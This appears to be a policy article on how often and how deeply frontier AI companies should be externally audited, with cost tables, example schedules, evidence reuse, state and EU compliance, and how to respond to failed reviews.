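| 1, limited: $300,000 to $600,000 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
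| 2, moderate: $1 million or more | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key models; samples of training logs; safety cases; decision records; interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; test results chosen to look good | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
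| 3, high: several million dollars a year | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; relevant internal messages; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs; changes that undo earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
| 4, very high: several million dollars a year | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on the chips; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

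These prices are rough and very uncertain estimates. Automation could lower them, but auditors may spend the savings on more computing power if the consequences of a missed fault grow.

Reviewers at levels 1 and 2 assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so those levels suit a company that makes mistakes but give little protection against one that hides them. A level 1 reviewer may conclude that she found nothing dangerous in three weeks of testing. A level 2 reviewer can also, for example, repeat the company's own tests and confirm that managers followed the release procedure for that model.

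Even an accurate level 1 finding can mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this happens. The reviewer may test the flagship model while a customised version with weaker safeguards is in use elsewhere. The company may relax a filter after the review. A model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may cause harm once engineers connect it to other tools. A company may protect its public product well but leave the computers that store the weights exposed.

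Deeper reviews cover more systems, which can make their test results less reliable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says that results vary for more reasons as testers move from a single model to a whole system or a group of agents. But much of the extra work at level 2 is reading records and interviewing staff, to which her objection applies less.

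Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggest this might mean companies that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best of its time. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of that year, level 3 possibly in early 2027 and level 4 possibly in late 2027, provided people invested enough in the methods. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has some of the access that level 3 requires, but it can't see the models' architecture. A schedule for the coming year should therefore rely mainly on levels 1 and 2.

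### Four schedules for the same company

This section compares schedules for a hypothetical developer that each year makes three evenly spaced major releases, six smaller updates and one serious mistake that causes an incident. The comparison assumes that a level 1 review takes one month and a level 2 review takes three, that faults start at random moments, and that reviewers find every fault within their scope.

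The company also needs money to investigate the incident. METR (2026) estimates that the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 in free API credits. A paid team would also charge for its time. If that time cost $600,000, as much as the most expensive level 1 review, the total would be $1 million, so the table adds this amount to every budget.

| Schedule | Reviews per year | Total with incident reserve | Average wait for a review to start | Average wait for its findings |
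|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level 2 review a year | At least $1 million | At least $2 million | 6 months | 9 months |
| Level 1 before each major release | $0.9 million to $1.8 million | $1.9 million to $2.8 million | 2 months | 3 months, for the tested model only |
| Both | $1.9 million to $2.8 million or more | $2.9 million to $3.8 million or more | 2 or 6 months | 3 months for the tested model, 9 for the rest of the company |
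| Level 2 every quarter | At least $4 million | At least $5 million | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |

The annual review and the release reviews cost similar amounts but catch different faults. Suppose managers have started signing the release checklist before the test results arrive. A level 1 reviewer will probably see a signed checklist and accept it. A level 2 reviewer who compares the dates and interviews the managers has a good chance of finding the problem, but on average she reports it nine months after it began, by which time the company has made two or three major releases. The release reviewer can find a different kind of fault, such as a weak filter on the newest model, before the model goes on sale.

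The quarterly schedule costs four times as much as the annual one but only halves the wait for findings, from nine months to four and a half, because each review takes three months. The next review would also start as soon as the last one ended, so staff would have reviewers asking for documents and interviews all year. At that price, the company should consider embedded evaluators, who wouldn't have to start again each quarter. Reviews every six months would cost at least $2 million and cut the wait to six months, which is a much better return on the extra money.

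Quarterly reviews also fit this company's calendar badly. If it releases models on 1 April, 1 August and 1 December, and reviews finish at the end of each quarter, the April model's review ends the day before its release. But the last review before the August release ends a month ahead of it, and the last one before the December release ends two months ahead, so the reviewers may not see the finished version of either model.

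The six smaller updates cause a problem for all these schedules. With the major releases, the company makes nine changes a year, or one about every 40 days. If reviewers test only the major releases, and the updates are evenly spread between them, customers spend only a third of the year using a version that outsiders have tested. A full level 1 review of every version would solve this but cost $2.7 million to $5.4 million a year.

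### A better plan for the example

A better schedule combines the two kinds of review and removes the overlap. A level 2 review includes tests of at least one system, so a level 2 review that ends just before a major release can replace that release's level 1 review. The company could hold level 1 reviews in March and July, before the April and August releases. The level 2 reviewers could arrive in September, spend two months on records and interviews, and test the December model in November. If they report their findings from the records and interviews at the end of October, the company has a month before the release to correct any problems.

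Each smaller update then needs only a check of what has changed. If such a check takes a fifth of the work of the cheapest level 1 review, it costs $60,000, or $360,000 for all six updates. With two level 1 reviews, a $1 million level 2 review and the incident reserve, the whole plan costs between about $3.0 million and $3.6 million, plus the monitoring software. The reviewers are on site or testing for about five months of the year, not counting the short checks. Outsiders review every version customers use, though they review the minor ones less closely.

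Company-wide faults still go unreported for nine months on average. The reviewers can cut this to about seven and a half months by reporting serious faults as they find them instead of saving them for the final report. The release reviewers could also spend a day or two of each visit on one company-wide control, chosen at random.

The incident reserve is an average. If incidents happen at random, averaging one a year, about 37% of years will have none and 26% will have two or more. The company should carry unspent money forward and agree in advance where it would find more. The estimate also covers only a fairly narrow investigation. The Decoder reports that METR would like the most thorough investigations to include experiments in which developers remove parts of the training data to see how those parts influenced the behaviour. These experiments could cost much more if developers have to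 retrain a large model.

Incident reviews take time as well as money. Wijk and colleagues published their report on the Hugging Face attack 28 days after agreeing on terms. Rapid reviews in other fields take six to eight weeks, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. The company should either hire a separate team for incidents or accept that an incident in June may take its reviewers away from the July release review.

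### How to avoid repeating work

Reviewing the same areas too often raises costs and causes what the internal audit literature calls "assurance fatigue", as the same few engineers repeatedly explain the same systems.

Reviewers can test fewer controls each year by reusing evidence on those that haven't changed. Suppose a company has 60 controls, divided equally between high, moderate and low risk. If reviewers test the high-risk controls every year, the moderate-risk ones every two years and the low-risk ones every three, they test about 37 a year instead of 60. They can also retest a few of the others at random, in case one has changed without the company noticing. Old evidence about the model itself is much less useful once the company has retrained it.

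When the company updates a product, the reviewer can start from a list of changes. The EU Code requires a changelog with each updated report on a model, so companies that sign it already need to keep one. The reviewer should check the list against the system, because engineers may leave out changes they consider trivial. At level 2, she can also use statistical patterns in the model's answers to confirm that customers are using the one she tested.

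Homewood and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the cost of each review. The company can appoint one person to handle the reviewers' requests, involve its lawyers early and hold a structured meeting at the start. It can also run an internal review beforehand, so that the outside reviewers don't spend expensive hours on faults that staff could have found. The outside reviewers should still test some areas that the internal team passed.

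A company can often use the same evidence to comply with several laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of those in California and New York. Where the laws differ, a company can save effort by testing itself against the stricter version. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois and New York give companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. A company whose drill shows that staff can report within 72 hours doesn't need a separate drill for California's 15-day limit, but it does need one for the shorter deadlines that apply when lives are in danger.

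The annual audit that Illinois will require covers compliance with the law and the internal controls meant to ensure it. A level 2 review could provide most of the evidence, but the auditor's report has to explain each departure from the law and recommend improvements. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. The company in the example changes its product about every 40 days, so findings about the current version may be nearly out of date when the public reads them. The report should therefore state which version each finding concerns.

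The EU Code also requires a company to send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The company can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will go on sale within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one that has already been assessed. In the example, the company could attach the level 1 report from March to its June update and the level 2 report to its December update.

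It may be difficult to find one reviewer qualified for all of this. In an opinion article in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski argue that Illinois has required an audit from a profession that doesn't yet exist. Accounting firms can check a company against a set of controls but lack experience with frontier models. Specialist evaluators know the models but rarely certify compliance, and many have research relationships with the companies they would audit. The Malackowskis founded a company that provides AI assurance, so they would benefit from a new profession, but the skills gap they describe is real. An accounting firm could fill much of it by subcontracting to a specialist evaluator, an arrangement Homewood and colleagues suggest for compliance reviews.

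The timing could make the shortage worse. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California has until 1 January 2028 to certify independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the Illinois audits begin on the same day. California may also set its own standard for an adequate audit, since Jefferson Public Radio reports that Governor Newsom's expert group is considering the question. Companies would do well to book an auditor in 2027. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty takes effect, which would show how much evidence the company can reuse.

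### What to do when a company fails a review

If a reviewer finds that a company has broken its own rules, the company can follow one of three policies that Homewood and colleagues describe: carry on as planned, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in full. The company should choose a policy before the review and name the actions it would delay and the areas that count as key. One possible key area is the process for deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

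Carrying on as planned is the least disruptive option, and the authors think it may appeal to a company having its first review, such as a trial audit. But it gives managers little reason to fix problems and gives outsiders no assurance that they will.

Delaying everything until the company complies in full gives the strongest incentive, but it is hard to sustain. If a company has 60 controls, each with an independent 98% chance of being in order on a given day, the chance that all 60 are in order is 30%. The company would then have to postpone about seven releases in ten. If only ten controls count as key, it would postpone fewer than two in ten. This helps explain why Homewood and colleagues choose key areas even in the most thorough version of their proposal.

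The best response also depends on the date of the review:

- **Before a training run**, the company should wait until every security control for that run is in order, because it can't undo a theft of the weights. The list is short enough to make full compliance realistic.
- **Before a release on the company's own servers**, it should wait for the key areas and give the remaining faults a deadline, since it can still correct or withdraw the product. An open-weight release should wait for full compliance with every control that concerns the model, because it is irreversible.
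- **After a smaller update**, it can usually carry on while it fixes the fault, provided it can restore the old version quickly. An update that removes a safeguard needs the same treatment as a release.
- **At an annual review**, there may be nothing to delay that day. A serious finding should therefore hold up the next major release or the next expansion of internal use.
- **After an incident**, the activity that caused it should stay off until the controls that failed have passed a new test.

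Both kinds of delay give staff a reason to make a quick repair that satisfies the reviewer without solving the problem. The reviewer should also test for similar failures, as she should after an incident. According to the internal audit paper, extra reviews every three or six months are appropriate after a serious failure, to confirm that a repair lasts.

Homewood and colleagues also expect that a company may want to agree with a finding before it delays anything. This is understandable, because reviewers make mistakes, but it would let managers avoid a delay by rejecting the findings that are most expensive to act on. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending unresolved disputes to something like arbitration. The contract could give the arbitrator ten working days and keep the action on hold in the meantime. The company would then lose at most two weeks to a dispute, and would gain nothing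 by raising one just to stall.

### A checklist for judging a schedule

Someone outside the company may not get answers to all the questions below. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, and readers can reasonably do the same when a company won't describe its review schedule.

| Question | Sign of a bad schedule |
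|---|---|
| What does each review examine, and how quickly does that change? | Every review happens just before a release, and none covers internal use or the company's security |
| What assurance level does each review reach? | The company announces an "independent audit" without giving its length or the reviewer's access |
| When will the findings arrive? | The plan counts the months between reviews but not the length of each one |
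| When does each conclusion expire? | The company still cites a review of a model it has since retrained |
| Who decides whether a change is material? | The company decides alone and compares each update only with the previous one |
| For how much of the year are customers using a version that outsiders have checked? | Nobody outside the company looks at smaller updates |
| What will the company delay if it fails? | Managers decide after they have read the findings |
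| Who will investigate an incident, and with what money? | The investigation would use the budget and staff of the next release review |
| Who learns of a postponed review? | Managers can move the date without telling the board or the public |

If a company's review schedule has never delayed anything, the controls may work well, or nobody may be enforcing the results. In the example with ten key controls, a company making three releases a year would have about a one in six chance of going three years without a delay. Such a record doesn't prove that the schedule is weak, but it is a good reason to ask for the reviewers' original findings and check what the company did about them.
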